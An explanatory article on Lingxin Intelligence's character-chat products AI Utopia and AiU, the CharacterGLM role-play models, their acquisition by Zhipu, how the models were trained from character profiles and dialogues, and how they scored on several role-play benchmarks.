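# AI Utopia and CharacterGLM: Lingxin Intelligence's character platform and role-play models

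## Lingxin and its platform, from AI Utopia to AiU

AI Utopia (AI乌托邦) is a Chinese website where a user writes a short description of a character and then chats with it. Lingxin Intelligence (聆心智能), a Beijing company that grew out of Tsinghua University's computer science department, launched the site in December 2022. In August 2023 the company released CharacterGLM, a family of language models for playing characters in Chinese, and began testing AiU, an online community for creating and chatting with characters. Zhipu, a larger Beijing AI developer that also grew out of Tsinghua, agreed to buy Lingxin in September 2023.

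A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict which words come next. It writes by repeating that prediction, starting from a text called the prompt. In a chat product, the prompt usually contains the operator's instructions, followed by the earlier turns of the conversation and the user's latest message. Adding a character description to the prompt is the simplest way to make a model speak as, for example, a detective from a novel or an older sister the user has invented. Developers can also fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on examples of the behavior they want. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so it affects every later conversation, while a prompt affects only the conversation that contains it. CharacterGLM uses both methods. Its developers fine-tuned it for role-play in general, and a written description in the prompt defines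 each particular character.

An AI companion product offers such a model for company more than for work. People use it to chat, confide in someone or act out a story. A general assistant can be accurate and bland and still serve its users, but a companion fails them if it forgets what they said yesterday or drops its character halfway through a scene. Most of what Lingxin set out to build follows from that difference.

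### A company out of a university laboratory

Huang Minlie, an associate professor in Tsinghua's Department of Computer Science and Technology, founded the company, which registered in Beijing on 19 November 2021 as Beijing Lingxin Intelligent Technology. The technology news site TechNode lists his research areas as natural language processing, dialogue systems, text generation and sentiment analysis. He belongs to Tsinghua's CoAI group, which works on conversational AI and had studied empathetic dialogue for years before the company existed. According to Yang (2023), in *Lingxin Intelligence Completes the PreA round of Financing*, other core members came from Tsinghua, Carnegie Mellon University and Google.

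Lingxin called its goal the "super-anthropomorphic" large model (超拟人大模型). The phrase is closer to a slogan than a technical category, but the company said such a model should be controllable, configurable and human-like. A user should be able to use a few simple settings to create an agent with its own knowledge, personality and style. Lingxin's broader stated vision was AI companions in every part of human life.

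The company's work on emotional support came out of the same line of research. Lingxin built Emohaa, an emotional support chatbot, on its generative model. With the mental health platform Haoxinqing (好心情), it also launched what it described as China's first AI "digital human" for psychological companionship.

### AI Utopia as a user met it

AI Utopia was Lingxin's first product. The user typed a simple description of a character, the system produced an AI to match, and the conversation began. Yang stresses how quick this was and how little the user had to supply. Users did not need to write sample dialogue or train anything, whereas the developers of older chatbots had to script a personality in advance or collect data for it.

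Yang's account of AI Utopia's early form explains what the site was for but gives little detail about what using it was like. It mentions no price and no limit on the length or number of conversations, and it includes no sample conversations. It also lists no ready-made characters, so it is uncertain whether a first-time visitor could talk to one before writing a description.

AI Utopia launched with an earlier model than CharacterGLM. Yang attributes the site to a "super-anthropomorphic" model that Lingxin had developed itself. CharacterGLM builds on ChatGLM, a general-purpose chat model that Zhipu released in March 2023, three months after AI Utopia opened. Yang does not give the earlier model's size, but he says the team had experience of training at the scale of hundreds of billions, presumably of parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns). CharacterGLM's results therefore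 do not show how good the conversations were for AI Utopia's first users. Lingxin may have moved the site to CharacterGLM later, but this is unconfirmed.

In February 2023, soon after the launch, Lingxin announced a pre-A round, a small early financing that comes before a company's first large one. SEE Fund led the round, and existing shareholders joined it. ChatGPT had appeared a few months earlier, and SEE Fund's investors said it had renewed the market's attention to AI and its underlying technology. They hoped Lingxin would become one of the basic platforms for dialogue agents. TechNode reported that Zhipu also took part, as it had in Lingxin's first, "angel" round in 2021. Zhipu, which eventually bought Lingxin, had therefore been a shareholder almost from the beginning, with a stake of about 5 percent.

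### CharacterGLM and AiU

In early August 2023 Lingxin released CharacterGLM, which combined its work on characters with Zhipu's models. The two companies developed it from Zhipu's GLM series. The fullest account of the launch is by the reporter Zheng (2023), in *聆心智能发布超拟人大模型,使AI兼具“智商”与“情商”*, where the headline describes the model as giving AI both "IQ" and "EQ". The argument for the model was that successive models had become cleverer but were still poor at sensing and responding to a user's mood.

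Zheng Shuliang, a co-founder of Lingxin, presented the model as having six capabilities: personality, knowledge, ability, socialization, growth and values. Some of these are closer to aims than to features. "Personality" meant that a character showed consistent attitudes, opinions and ways of speaking, and "values" meant that its replies respected human ethics. "Socialization" included empathetic replies suited to the user's current mood, for which Lingxin drew on the CoAI group's research. "Ability" covered humanlike reasoning and nonverbal expression, so that a character could describe gestures and facial expressions as well as speak. The company hoped this would make the chat less dull.

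The "knowledge" capability is the most concrete of the six, because the co-founder explained how it works. Besides searching the internet, the system picks out information from both sides of the conversation and saves it in a private database, which serves as the character's memory. When the character replies, the system draws on what was said before and on the character's own details, so that the answer fits both. The database is needed because a chat model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and in a long relationship with a character the early conversations eventually fall outside that limit. A database can keep the user's name, a quarrel or a favorite food after the original exchange no longer fits. The co-founder called the problem "catastrophic forgetting", although researchers normally use that term for a model's loss of old skills when it trains on new material.

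At the launch, Lingxin also claimed faster and cheaper operation, more detailed character settings, longer conversations, and the ability to learn several styles from small amounts of data. It published no measurements with these claims.

AiU was the consumer product Lingxin built on the new model. It was in closed testing when Zheng described it as an "interest community" connecting people and AI. As on AI Utopia, users created characters, chose their personalities and backgrounds, and chatted with them freely. AiU put new emphasis on how characters changed over time. They were meant to remember a user's preferences and personal information, so that the user could keep shaping them through conversation long after writing the first description. They were also supposed to "learn" and "feel" the outside world continuously, each developing along its own path.

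It is unclear how AiU's characters would change over time. Internet search and the memory store could explain much of it, because a character that can look up today's news and recall last week's conversation will seem to change even if the underlying model stays the same. Retraining a separate model for every character would be far more expensive, and nothing in the launch account suggests it. Zhang Yuwei, who led work on the product, summed it up in an English slogan, "Ai by U, Ai for U, Ai with U", and promised users practical help as well as companionship.

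AiU's community element also went beyond what Yang had reported of AI Utopia, a place for one person and one invented character. Zheng does not say whether AiU's users could share their characters or talk to those made by others, so the known features don't establish that it was a community. Lingxin meanwhile offered CharacterGLM to businesses, and its chief executive, Zhang Yijia, said the company meant to serve both individuals and firms.

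TechNode reported that in August 2023 Lingxin had begun invitation-only testing of Echo, a large language model for empathy and companionship that it had developed with Tsinghua's CoAI laboratory. Echo may well have been another name for CharacterGLM or AiU, since the month, laboratory and purpose all match their launch, but neither fits exactly. TechNode calls Echo a model, while AiU, which was in closed testing by Zheng's account, was a product. CharacterGLM was a model, but Lingxin had already formally released it, with Zhipu as the partner. Neither TechNode's account nor Zheng's links Echo to either one, so it could also have been a separate model.

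### The sale to Zhipu

The Chinese business outlet 36Kr reported on 22 September 2023 that Zhipu had fully acquired Lingxin. Zhipu was founded in June 2019, also by people from Tsinghua, and by the time of the report its ChatGLM models had made it one of the better-known Chinese developers. It already owned CharacterGLM's base model, and the deal added the company that specialized in characters.

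Zhipu disclosed the terms of its purchase of Lingxin when it prepared to list in Hong Kong at the end of 2025. In September 2023 it had signed agreements to buy about 94.98 percent of Lingxin from nine shareholders, including Huang, which brought its holding to 100 percent. It paid 73,004,600 yuan (roughly $10 million) in cash and completed the payments on 24 October 2024. The parties negotiated the price with reference to an independent valuation of Lingxin's net assets as of 31 May 2023. If the talks began around that date, the two companies were already discussing a sale before they launched CharacterGLM together in August.

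These terms conflict with press reports from the time. TechNode, citing 36Kr, reported that an industry insider put Lingxin's valuation at "hundreds of millions of yuan" when the deal closed, but the disclosed price implies a value of about 77 million yuan for the whole company. The disclosed figure deserves more weight because Zhipu gave it in a regulated share offering and the insider was anonymous. The insider may have meant a valuation from a funding round, which reflects investors' hopes for a young company and can be far higher than the value of its assets.

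Zhipu reported goodwill of 39.4 million yuan at the end of 2023, up from zero a year earlier. Goodwill is the part of a purchase price that exceeds the value of the assets a buyer can separately identify, such as cash, equipment or software. All of it very probably came from the Lingxin purchase. If so, about half of the price was for things like the team's skills and the expected benefits of joining the two businesses. The purchase was modest for Zhipu, which spent 529 million yuan on research and development in 2023, about seven times what it paid for Lingxin. Zhipu said it bought Lingxin to expand its share of the Chinese AI market.

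### After the takeover

As part of Zhipu, Lingxin was drawn into the technology dispute between the United States and China. The US government's Federal Register (2025) for 16 January lists both Zhipu and Beijing Lingxin Intelligent Technology as additions to the Entity List. American companies need a government license to supply listed businesses with goods and technology that fall under US export rules. Zhipu has confirmed that the decision covered the parent company and nine subsidiaries.

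The US Department of Commerce listed 25 companies based in China and two in Singapore that week and accused them of supporting Beijing's military advance, according to the news agency Report's *Chinese AI firm Zhipu strongly opposes inclusion in US export control entity list* (2025), citing the South China Morning Post. The accusation covered the whole group and is hard to connect with a website for inventing characters. Zhipu replied that the decision had no factual basis. According to Yicai Global's *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big Business Impact*, it also said that it had all the core technology it needed and expected no significant effect on its business.

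Despite the listing, Zhipu's shares began trading in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026 under the name Knowledge Atlas Technology and rose more than 13 percent that day, giving the company a market value of about HK$57.89 billion, China Daily (2026) reported. Beijing Lingxin was still a wholly owned subsidiary at that point, as was a sister company, Shenzhen Lingxin Intelligent. Zhipu had not written down any of the goodwill by June 2025, so it did not think the business it had bought had lost its value.

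The fate of the two consumer products is much harder to establish. Zhipu's list of its milestones from 2019 to 2025, prepared for the share offering, includes its chat assistant, video generator and coding model, but not AI Utopia, AiU or CharacterGLM. The omission shows only that these products had become marginal to how Zhipu presented itself, since a subsidiary can keep running a small website that its parent doesn't think worth mentioning to investors.

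An online directory of AI tools lists *AI Utopia PRO* as a platform for creating personalized characters that are more controllable, human-like and secure. The link leads to AI Utopia's original address, so the "PRO" version was probably a later edition of the same site. However, the uses listed, such as improving work efficiency and automating tasks, would suit almost any software, so the entry is weak evidence of what the PRO version offered. The entry is also undated and doesn't show whether the site still works. It is not known whether AI Utopia was still running in 2026 or whether AiU ever opened to the general public.

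## How CharacterGLM is built from profiles and dialogues

A general chat model can play a character from instructions alone, but it tends to slip out of character as the conversation goes on. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *CharacterGLM*, set out to train models that would stay in character for longer. The team, from Tsinghua, Lingxin, Zhipu and Renmin University, posted the preprint in November 2023, three months after the launch. They attributed the problem partly to training data. Developers build general models to solve tasks, so they often train them on short exchanges, while everyday conversations run longer. This gives the models few examples of how to keep a character consistent for twenty turns.

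Earlier research on "persona-based dialogue" had given models a few facts about a speaker, usually just a name, a gender and some hobbies. A model can mention that it likes hiking and still not sound like a distinct person. Character.AI, an American company, already ran a popular service with much more detailed characters, but it kept its model closed, so outside researchers could not study it.

Zhou and colleagues named their task character-based dialogue, or CharacterDial. The user describes a character in a written profile, and the model converses as that character, reflecting the character's worldview, values and the facts of its life. The character can be fictional, like the Monkey King Sun Wukong, or real, like the writer Lu Xun. Persona-based dialogue is a narrower case of the same task, in which the profile contains less information.

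### What goes into a profile

A profile describes a character's attributes and behaviors. Attributes are fixed or slowly changing facts about the character, and they mostly affect what it says. Behaviors are its ways of speaking and reacting, and they mostly affect tone and style. Zhou and colleagues sort attributes into seven categories. The table applies their scheme to Shen Bo, an invented retired ferry captain.

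| Part of the profile | What it covers | Shen Bo |
|---|---|---|
| Identities | Name, gender, age, birth date, occupation, home, family, belongings | 61, a retired ferry captain in Wuhan |
| Interests | Likes and dislikes | Likes fishing, dislikes smartphones |
| Viewpoints | Worldview, philosophy of life, values | Thinks a promise matters more than money |
| Experiences | Past and present | Thirty-five years on Yangtze ferries |
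| Achievements | Awards and honors | A city medal for a rescue in fog |
| Social relationships | Ties to parents, teachers, classmates and others | Uncle of the user, Xiaomei |
| Other | Skills and specialties | Can read the weather from the clouds |
| Behavior: linguistic features | Catchphrases, dialect, style, favorite words | Often says "slow is steady" |
| Behavior: personality | Traits such as gentleness or coldness | Gruff but kind |

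Behavior is the less developed half. In principle it also covers emotional expression and patterns of interaction, but Zhou and colleagues name only linguistic features and personality when they list what CharacterGLM takes into account. Shen Bo's reaction to an insult, for example, would have to follow from the description "gruff but kind".

The model card for the CoAI group's *CharacterGLM-6B*, the smallest of the models, includes a profile of Su Mengyuan, a singer and actress who became famous through a talent show, writes her own songs and supports charities. Almost all of the profile consists of attributes. The only habit of speech it gives her is a fondness for "we" and "together", which shows her team spirit. A second profile describes the user as a film director whom she respects as a mentor, which establishes from the start how she should treat him.

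### Four sources of dialogue

The team wanted conversations with four kinds of character: celebrities, figures from daily life (including pets), characters from games and fiction, and "virtual love" partners such as the overbearing boss, a stock character in Chinese romances. It collected these conversations in four ways.

The most direct material came from crowd workers who role-played in pairs. One worker chose a familiar character and wrote its profile, using Baidu's online encyclopedia or Wikipedia for reference. The other played a second character from the same world or spoke as a user, and had to try each role at least once. The first worker opened with a greeting in character, and the pair then made up a storyline or took one from the character's background.

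To collect more dialogues with greater variety, the team used OpenAI's GPT-4. It prompted GPT-4 for a profile of the character, then a profile of the other speaker, and finally a topic and a conversation between the two. The prompt had slots for gender, relationship and type of character, which let the team balance these across the dialogues. GPT-4's Chinese often read like formal written prose, so workers rewrote it to sound like speech. Part of CharacterGLM's training data therefore came from GPT-4, and the team later tested the two models against each other.

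Workers also copied dialogues from novels and scripts by hand. Zhou and colleagues judged this too hard to automate because a scene may depend on events several pages earlier, include a third speaker, or convey much of its meaning through gestures. The workers chose only conversations between two people and summarized a profile for each. The team used only works that the base model had not been trained on, so that the passages would be new to it.

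These three sources were enough to train a prototype, which the team opened to early users, who created characters, chatted with them, and edited unsatisfactory replies until they were happy with them. This gave the team examples of its own model's mistakes paired with corrections, which the other sources could not provide. Inspectors checked the dialogues from all four sources, marked weak passages, and had them corrected.

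Zhou and colleagues released only part of this corpus, 1,034 dialogues with 250 characters, all from the paired role-play. They do not report the size of the full corpus or how much of it came from each source, so outsiders cannot tell how far CharacterGLM depends on GPT-4's writing or on its users' corrections. The released dialogues contain 32,816 utterances, 16,312 by characters and 16,504 by users, and average almost 16 rounds each. The average utterance is about 24 Chinese characters long and the average profile 273, though the paper does not name the unit and Chinese characters are only the probable one.

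### From profile to training example

Workers filled in each profile piece by piece, then turned it into a fluent description, called the character prompt, because a language model trains on running text. Shen Bo's prompt might describe him as a gruff but kind 61-year-old who lives in Wuhan, spent thirty-five years on the Yangtze ferries, often says "slow is steady", and has a niece named Xiaomei.

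The team then had Anthropic's Claude 2 summarize, paraphrase or restyle each prompt to produce more versions of it. A summary of Shen Bo might keep only his catchphrase and the fact that he is a gruff old captain, and a restyled version might have him introduce himself. Zhou and colleagues wanted CharacterGLM to handle descriptions it had not seen, because users write profiles in many different ways and a model trained only on the workers' tidy paragraphs might handle a one-line note poorly.

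Next, the team joined the prompt to a dialogue. Suppose Xiaomei tells her uncle, Shen Bo, that she wants to quit her new job after a week, and he answers that everyone is seasick in the first week and that slow is steady. The training example is one continuous text, with the description of Shen Bo followed by Xiaomei's complaint, his answer and the rest of their conversation. In Zhipu's fine-tuning guide, *用LLamaFactory微调CharacterGLM*, the developer also inserts the speakers' names into their turns.

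Fine-tuning adjusts ChatGLM so that it gives such text a higher probability. The starting point was already a capable chat model. According to its model card, *ChatGLM2-6B*, the base of the smallest CharacterGLM, had trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of Chinese and English (a token is a word or a piece of one) and then on human preferences. If the tokens of a training example are *x*₁ to *x*ₜ, with *T* tokens in all, the standard loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is:

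$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and *P* is the probability the model gives to the actual next token, given everything before it. The value of *m* is 1 for tokens that count toward the loss and 0 for the others. When Shen Bo's answer has reached "slow is", the next token, "steady", adds about 2.3 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 0.1, but only about 0.1 if the model gives it 0.9. The catchphrase is in the prompt, so the model can predict it better by using the description. Because the hundreds of characters have different habits, learning one manner of speaking would not help much, and the model does better if it learns to use whichever profile it is given.

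Zhou and colleagues do not give a formula for their training loss or say which turns it covers. Developers usually compute the loss only on the replies, which here would be Shen Bo's lines but not the description or Xiaomei's lines. If the team included every turn, they also trained CharacterGLM to write the user's lines, which is of little use in a companion.

Each version of a prompt goes with the same dialogue, so *N* dialogues with *k* variants besides the original make *N* × (*k* + 1) examples. The team does not report how many variants it used, but with three, for illustration, the 1,034 released dialogues would become 4,136 examples. This is an easy way to get more data, but it adds no new conversation, and Shen Bo's answer to his niece would appear four times, each time under a different description of him. The extra examples can make the model better at reading profiles, but they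 probably do little to widen the range of its replies.

In the last step, the team added the early users' corrected conversations to the fine-tuning data and trained the model again. Zhou and colleagues call this self-refinement, after a similar step in Google's dialogue model LaMDA, although people made the corrections. Replies were judged by whether they satisfied the user, which could conflict with the character's profile. For example, a user who softened Shen Bo's gruff answers would have taught the model to play him less faithfully.

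### Memory outside the model

This training does not give a character any memory of past conversations. The published method includes neither the web search nor the memory database that Zheng reported at the August launch. Zhou and colleagues list long-term memory and the growth of characters over time as problems for future work, although Lingxin had presented growth as one of the model's six capabilities.

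The two accounts are compatible if the search and the database were part of software around the model. That software could look up stored facts and add them to the prompt, where the model would process them like any other part of a profile. The memory would then be a feature of Lingxin's service rather than of the model itself. The example code for the open model passes it only the two speakers' names and descriptions and the conversation so far, so anyone who wants a longer memory has to build it.

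Lingxin's products were also ahead of the paper in letting characters talk to each other. Zheng reported that the company had recreated six characters from a hit television drama for a video app, where they talked in a group chat that users could join. Zhou and colleagues describe only dialogues between two speakers and leave interaction between AI characters to later research. A developer could still run a group chat by calling the model for each character in turn, though the model would have had no training in following several speakers.

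### Open and closed versions

CharacterGLM comes in three sizes, with 6, 12 and 66 billion parameters. The team promised to release the weights (the parameter values) of the smallest model. It offered the larger two only through an API, which lets a customer's software send text to the model and receive a reply. Customers cannot inspect these models or run them on their own machines.

The 6B model was released a little late. A reader pointed out on the preprint's Hugging Face page that the model's repository was still empty. The commit history of the CoAI group's *CharacterGLM-6B* (2024) dates the upload to 1 February 2024. Lingxin's own repository only directs visitors to the CoAI group's. The license, as SourcePulse's *CharacterGLM-6B* summarizes it, allows academic research but forbids commercial use, so a start-up could not use the free model to build a rival to AiU. The open model also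 scored lower than the closed CharacterGLM in *CharacterBench* (2024), a later test of role-play models.

The released dialogues may prove more useful than the weights, because developers can train newer models on them. Zhipu's guide explains how to do this with later GLM models and with Qwen, Alibaba's family of models. The work is also simpler with newer models because they have a system prompt, a separate slot for an operator's standing instructions. ChatGLM2-6B had no such slot when the team built the 6B version, so the developers had to write their own code to fit the profile in. The data file now has an English version of the dialogues alongside the Chinese.

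A revised paper appeared in the industry track of EMNLP 2024, a large conference on language technology. The authors changed "Chinese conversational AI characters" in the preprint's title to "social characters", though the training corpus was still Chinese. They also recast the attributes and behaviors as a character's inner social profile and outward social behavior.

### CharGLM-4

Zhipu continued the line under the shorter name CharGLM. In May 2026 its documentation index still listed CharGLM-4, next to Lingxin's emotional support chatbot Emohaa, but had no page for the earlier CharGLM-3. Both of Lingxin's specialties therefore survived, at least as services for developers, more than two years after the company lost its independence. Whether Zhipu still offered CharGLM-4 at the end of 2026 is unconfirmed.

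Zhipu's *CharGLM-4* page recommends the model for emotional companionship, game characters, virtual hosts and text adventures. The model costs 1 yuan per million tokens, and the page does not disclose its size or training data. Developers now describe the character in an ordinary system prompt. Zhipu's example is much shorter than the profiles of 2023. It uses two or three sentences to cast the model as the Song dynasty poet Su Dongpo, whose role is to help busy modern people take life more lightly. A user then tells him that work is going badly.

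Zhipu advertises "ultra-long" memory for CharGLM-4, but the model can take in only about 8,000 tokens at once. That is enough for a profile and about 160 rounds of conversation, but not for months of daily chat. This estimate assumes that each Chinese character takes one token and that profiles and utterances are as long as those in the released data.

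## How well CharacterGLM stays in character

Zhou and colleagues judged CharacterGLM on consistency (keeping to the attributes and behaviors in the profile), human-likeness (conversing as naturally as a person) and engagement (holding the user's interest). In 2023 they compared it with ten other models that could chat in Chinese, including the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and a role-play model from the Chinese company MiniMax. Developers have long since replaced those models, so the scores only show how CharacterGLM compared when it came out.

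### Ratings of whole conversations

The first test was a pointwise evaluation, in which raters score each model on its own. Ten annotators each created two characters and talked to every model for at least 20 turns. They then rated each model from 1 to 5 overall, on each of the three qualities, and on fluency, safety and correctness.

| Model | Overall | Consistency | Human-likeness | Engagement |
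|---|---|---|---|---|
| CharacterGLM-66B | 4.21 | 4.18 | 4.33 | 4.23 |
| GPT-4 | 4.15 | 4.33 | 4.00 | 3.97 |
| MiniMax | 4.10 | 4.18 | 4.05 | 4.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.49 | 3.83 | 3.23 | 3.38 |
| CharacterGLM-12B | 3.33 | 3.94 | 3.36 | 3.21 |
| CharacterGLM-6B | 3.08 | 3.73 | 3.49 | 2.92 |
| ChatGLM2 | 2.64 | 2.73 | 2.33 | 2.62 |

CharacterGLM's 66B model came first overall because raters found it more human and more engaging. GPT-4, a general model working from instructions, was best at keeping to the profile, which was the problem CharacterGLM's developers had set out to solve. MiniMax's model kept to the profile as well as CharacterGLM did.

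The overall lead of 0.06 is also too small to mean much. Ten annotators with two characters each make 20 conversations per model. The average of 20 whole-number ratings must be a multiple of 0.05, and the 66B model's 4.21 is not, so the annotators probably gave more than one rating per conversation. All the overall averages are consistent with 39 ratings per model. If that was the number, the 66B model received 164 points and GPT-4 received 162, and one slightly more generous annotator could have reversed the order.

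Model size strongly affected the scores. All three versions of CharacterGLM had the same kind of training, but the 6B and 12B models scored below GPT-3.5, which had no special training for role-play. The team did not test the 66B base model before its character training, so the effect of that training can't be separated from the effect of size. ChatGLM2, the general model from the same family, scored lowest, but Zhipu had not disclosed the size of the version tested. The openly released 6B model scored more than a point below the model in the headline result.

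### Counting errors turn by turn

The team also marked every reply in these conversations for five faults and one merit. A reply could break character (for instance, when an ancient figure talks about modern things), contradict the profile or the conversation, repeat earlier material, be incoherent or incomplete, or add nothing new. The merit was proactivity, meaning that the reply moved the conversation forward. The combined score is the sum of the five fault rates minus the proactivity rate, so a lower score is better. For the 66B model:

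$$8.0 + 1.2 + 5.3 + 2.9 + 3.4 - 5.1 = 15.7$$

| Share of replies (%) | CharacterGLM-66B | MiniMax | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of character | 8.0 | 10.9 | 3.5 |
| Contradiction | 1.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Repetition | 5.3 | 2.1 | 17.3 |
| Poor quality | 2.9 | 9.1 | 8.5 |
| Little information | 3.4 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| Proactivity | 5.1 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Combined score | 15.7 | 22.8 | 29.3 |

The 66B model had the best combined score of the 11 models, and MiniMax came second. Zhou and colleagues put the gap at about 4 percent in their text, but their table gives 7.1 points. The smaller figure may come from a version of the formula without proactivity, since the five fault rates alone add up to 20.8 for CharacterGLM and 24.4 for MiniMax, a gap of 3.6. About half of CharacterGLM's lead therefore comes from subtracting the rate of proactive replies from the total fault rate.

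The formula is hard to defend because it lets a reply that moves the plot along cancel one that breaks character, and a user would hardly feel that one makes up for the other. The combined score also isn't the percentage of bad replies. One reply can have several faults, so the score can exceed 100, as Claude 2's did at 114.6.

The out-of-character rate is the most direct measure of what the developers wanted, and the 66B model ranked fourth on it, behind GPT-4, Alibaba's Qwen and Baichuan. It broke character in 8 percent of its replies, so it would average 1.6 lapses in a 20-turn conversation, compared with 0.7 for GPT-4. GPT-4 lost its advantage because it repeated itself in about one reply in six.

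### Choosing between two replies

For the pairwise evaluation, the team took 24 characters from its test set and from conversations on the deployed system. Ten annotators talked to these characters for at least 20 turns. At each turn, they chose the better of two models' replies, and the conversation continued with that reply. If the two tied, it continued with one picked at random.

The 66B model won 44 percent of turns against GPT-4, tied 11 percent and lost 45 percent. Against MiniMax, it won 48 percent, tied 7 percent and lost 45 percent. It beat the 6B version by a much wider margin, winning 67 percent of turns and losing 31 percent. The results also varied by type of character. The next table gives the 66B model's lead in percentage points, wins minus losses.

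| Type of character | Lead over GPT-4 | Lead over MiniMax | Lead over GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | -8 | +14 | +4 |
| Daily life | -7 | -4 | +1 |
| Games and videos | -4 | +2 | +3 |
| Virtual love | +14 | +1 | +8 |

How much of this could be chance depends on the number of turns, which Zhou and colleagues do not report. If *w* and *l* are the shares of turns won and lost, *n* is the number of turns and the turns are independent, the standard error of the lead (roughly, how far it would typically vary by chance) is:

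$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{w + l - (w - l)^2}{n}}$$

One 20-turn conversation per character would give 480 turns and a standard error of 4.4 points, larger than the 3-point lead over MiniMax. If all ten annotators talked to all 24 characters, the 4,800 turns would reduce the standard error to 1.4 points. The true uncertainty is larger in both cases because turns in the same conversation depend on each other and on one annotator's taste. The overall results are best read as a near tie among the three models.

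The 14-point lead over GPT-4 on virtual-love characters is more likely to be real. If those characters made up a quarter of the turns, the lead's standard error would be between 2.8 and 8.9 points. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lead to the GPT models' more neutral manner, which suits emotional scenes poorly. CharacterGLM's training data also included romantic partners, and the researchers drew the test characters from their own collection, so the model was tested on a familiar kind of character.

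Annotators generally preferred longer replies. CharacterGLM led MiniMax by 5 points when its own reply was longer and trailed by 1 point when MiniMax's was longer. Interviews were an exception, with CharacterGLM ahead whether its reply was longer or shorter.

CharacterGLM trailed MiniMax by 3 points in the first five turns, then led by 2, 5 and 7 points in the next three groups of five. The developers put most weight on this change and took it as a sign of strength in long conversations. The pattern is encouraging for a model meant to stay in character for longer, but it did not appear in love scenes, where CharacterGLM led by 4 points, then by 1, then trailed by 8 before leading by 1 again. The test also gave both models the same conversation history, made up of the winning replies, so by turn 20 CharacterGLM was continuing a character that MiniMax had written almost half of. This shows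 how well it picks up an existing scene, but a user of AiU would need it to sustain one alone.

### Twenty turns and months of use

The 66B model scored 4.99 out of 5 for safety, but every model in the test scored at least 4.74. The rating measured whether replies met ethical standards, so an insult or dangerous advice could lower the score. It could not show whether a user gradually came to rely on a character and saw less of other people, since each reply in such a relationship might be kind and harmless.

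The engagement score has the same limit, because it came from paid testers in conversations of a few dozen turns. Zhou and colleagues valued engagement partly because it encourages a long-term connection with the character. But they did not follow anyone for as long as six months, so a high score doesn't show whether that connection helps or harms someone over that time.

### CharacterEval

Outside researchers soon tested CharacterGLM on characters its developers had not chosen. Quan Tu and three colleagues, none of them an author of the CharacterGLM paper, published CharacterEval in 2024. The survey *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a set of 1,785 Chinese dialogues with 77 characters from novels and scripts. It has 13 metrics and uses a scoring model trained on human ratings to assess the replies.

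CharacterGLM did poorly, ranking 15th of the 18 models listed in *Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The report reprints the scores beside those of Index-1.9B-Character, a small role-play model from the Chinese video site Bilibili. The table below adds the score of a newer model that plays characters in speech as well as text, from *OmniCharacter* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025).

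| Model | Overall | Character consistency | Conversational ability | Role-playing attractiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniCharacter | 3.221 | 2.941 | 3.516 | 3.206 |
| MiniMax | 3.135 | 2.718 | 3.784 | 2.902 |
| Index-1.9B-Character | 3.109 | 2.676 | 3.789 | 2.862 |
| GPT-4 | 3.006 | 2.697 | 3.448 | 2.873 |
| CharacterGLM | 2.937 | 2.493 | 3.623 | 2.695 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.381 | 2.101 | 2.749 | 2.293 |

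CharacterGLM's scores on individual metrics resemble its 2023 results more than its ranking does. In the breakdown by Zhang and colleagues, it scored 3.738 for human-likeness, well above GPT-4's 3.143 and close to MiniMax's 3.768. It was weak at showing who the character was, with the lowest score of all the models they list for bringing out the character's knowledge and the second lowest for behavior that fitted the persona. Short replies, like those in the released training data, may partly explain this, because they sound like ordinary chat but leave little room for biographical detail.

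Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Li and colleagues give the size of the CharacterGLM model behind these scores. Zhang and colleagues group it with the open models, which suggests it was the 6B version. If so, the CharacterEval scores don't test the claim that the 66B model matches GPT-4. Li and colleagues report the same figures for CharacterGLM, and state that they took the older models' scores from the original benchmark. CharacterGLM therefore still appears in tables from 2025 and 2026, but with scores measured in 2024.

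The two newer models show that others could overtake CharacterGLM with few resources. Index-1.9B-Character has only 1.9 billion parameters, not counting its vocabulary tables. Its developers used software to find a character's past lines relevant to the current exchange and add them to the prompt for the model to imitate. OmniCharacter started from Qwen2.5-7B, a general model that scored 2.804 on CharacterEval. Fine-tuning on the text of about 10,000 dialogues with 20 video game characters raised its score to 3.138, before the team added speech. This before-and-after comparison, which CharacterGLM's own tests lacked, suggests that role-play training can considerably improve a model of modest size.

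### CharacterBench

The CoAI group and Lingxin then built their own, larger test with the Fuxi AI Lab of the games company NetEase. *CharacterBench* contains 22,859 samples with human ratings, covers 3,956 characters and measures 11 dimensions, including memory, factual accuracy, emotional response and morality. CharacterEval's characters all came from fiction, but CharacterBench also includes celebrities, people from daily life and nonhuman characters such as animals and tools.

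Most replies in an ordinary chat don't show whether the model remembers a fact or respects the limits of the character's knowledge, so the researchers wrote questions that each tested one feature. For example, they asked a character from 17th-century England about computers, and a fluent explanation would count as a failure. Some qualities, such as human-likeness, show in any reply and need no special question.

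In Chinese, CharacterGLM scored 3.54 out of 5 and tied for 12th place among 18 models. Claude 3 Opus led with 3.82, while Zhipu's general model GLM-4 scored 3.71 and GPT-4 scored 3.69. GPT-3.5, which the 66B model had easily beaten in 2023, scored 3.66. The open 6B model came last with 3.21. On the team's English translation of the material, CharacterGLM scored 3.46 and the 6B model 3.19. The researchers concluded that a general model with a good character prompt could replace a specialized one.

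Bias in CharacterGLM's favor is unlikely, despite Lingxin's involvement in the test, because the researchers, including CharacterGLM's lead author and Huang, reported a result that went against their earlier work. The benchmark's automatic scoring is a bigger concern. Human annotators scored the samples used to build the benchmark, but a fine-tuned model called CharacterJudge scored the 18 competitors. In Chinese, its scores had an average correlation of 0.68 with human scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This was far better than the 0.48 for the best general model tested as a judge, but CharacterJudge's correlation for human-likeness was only 0.52.

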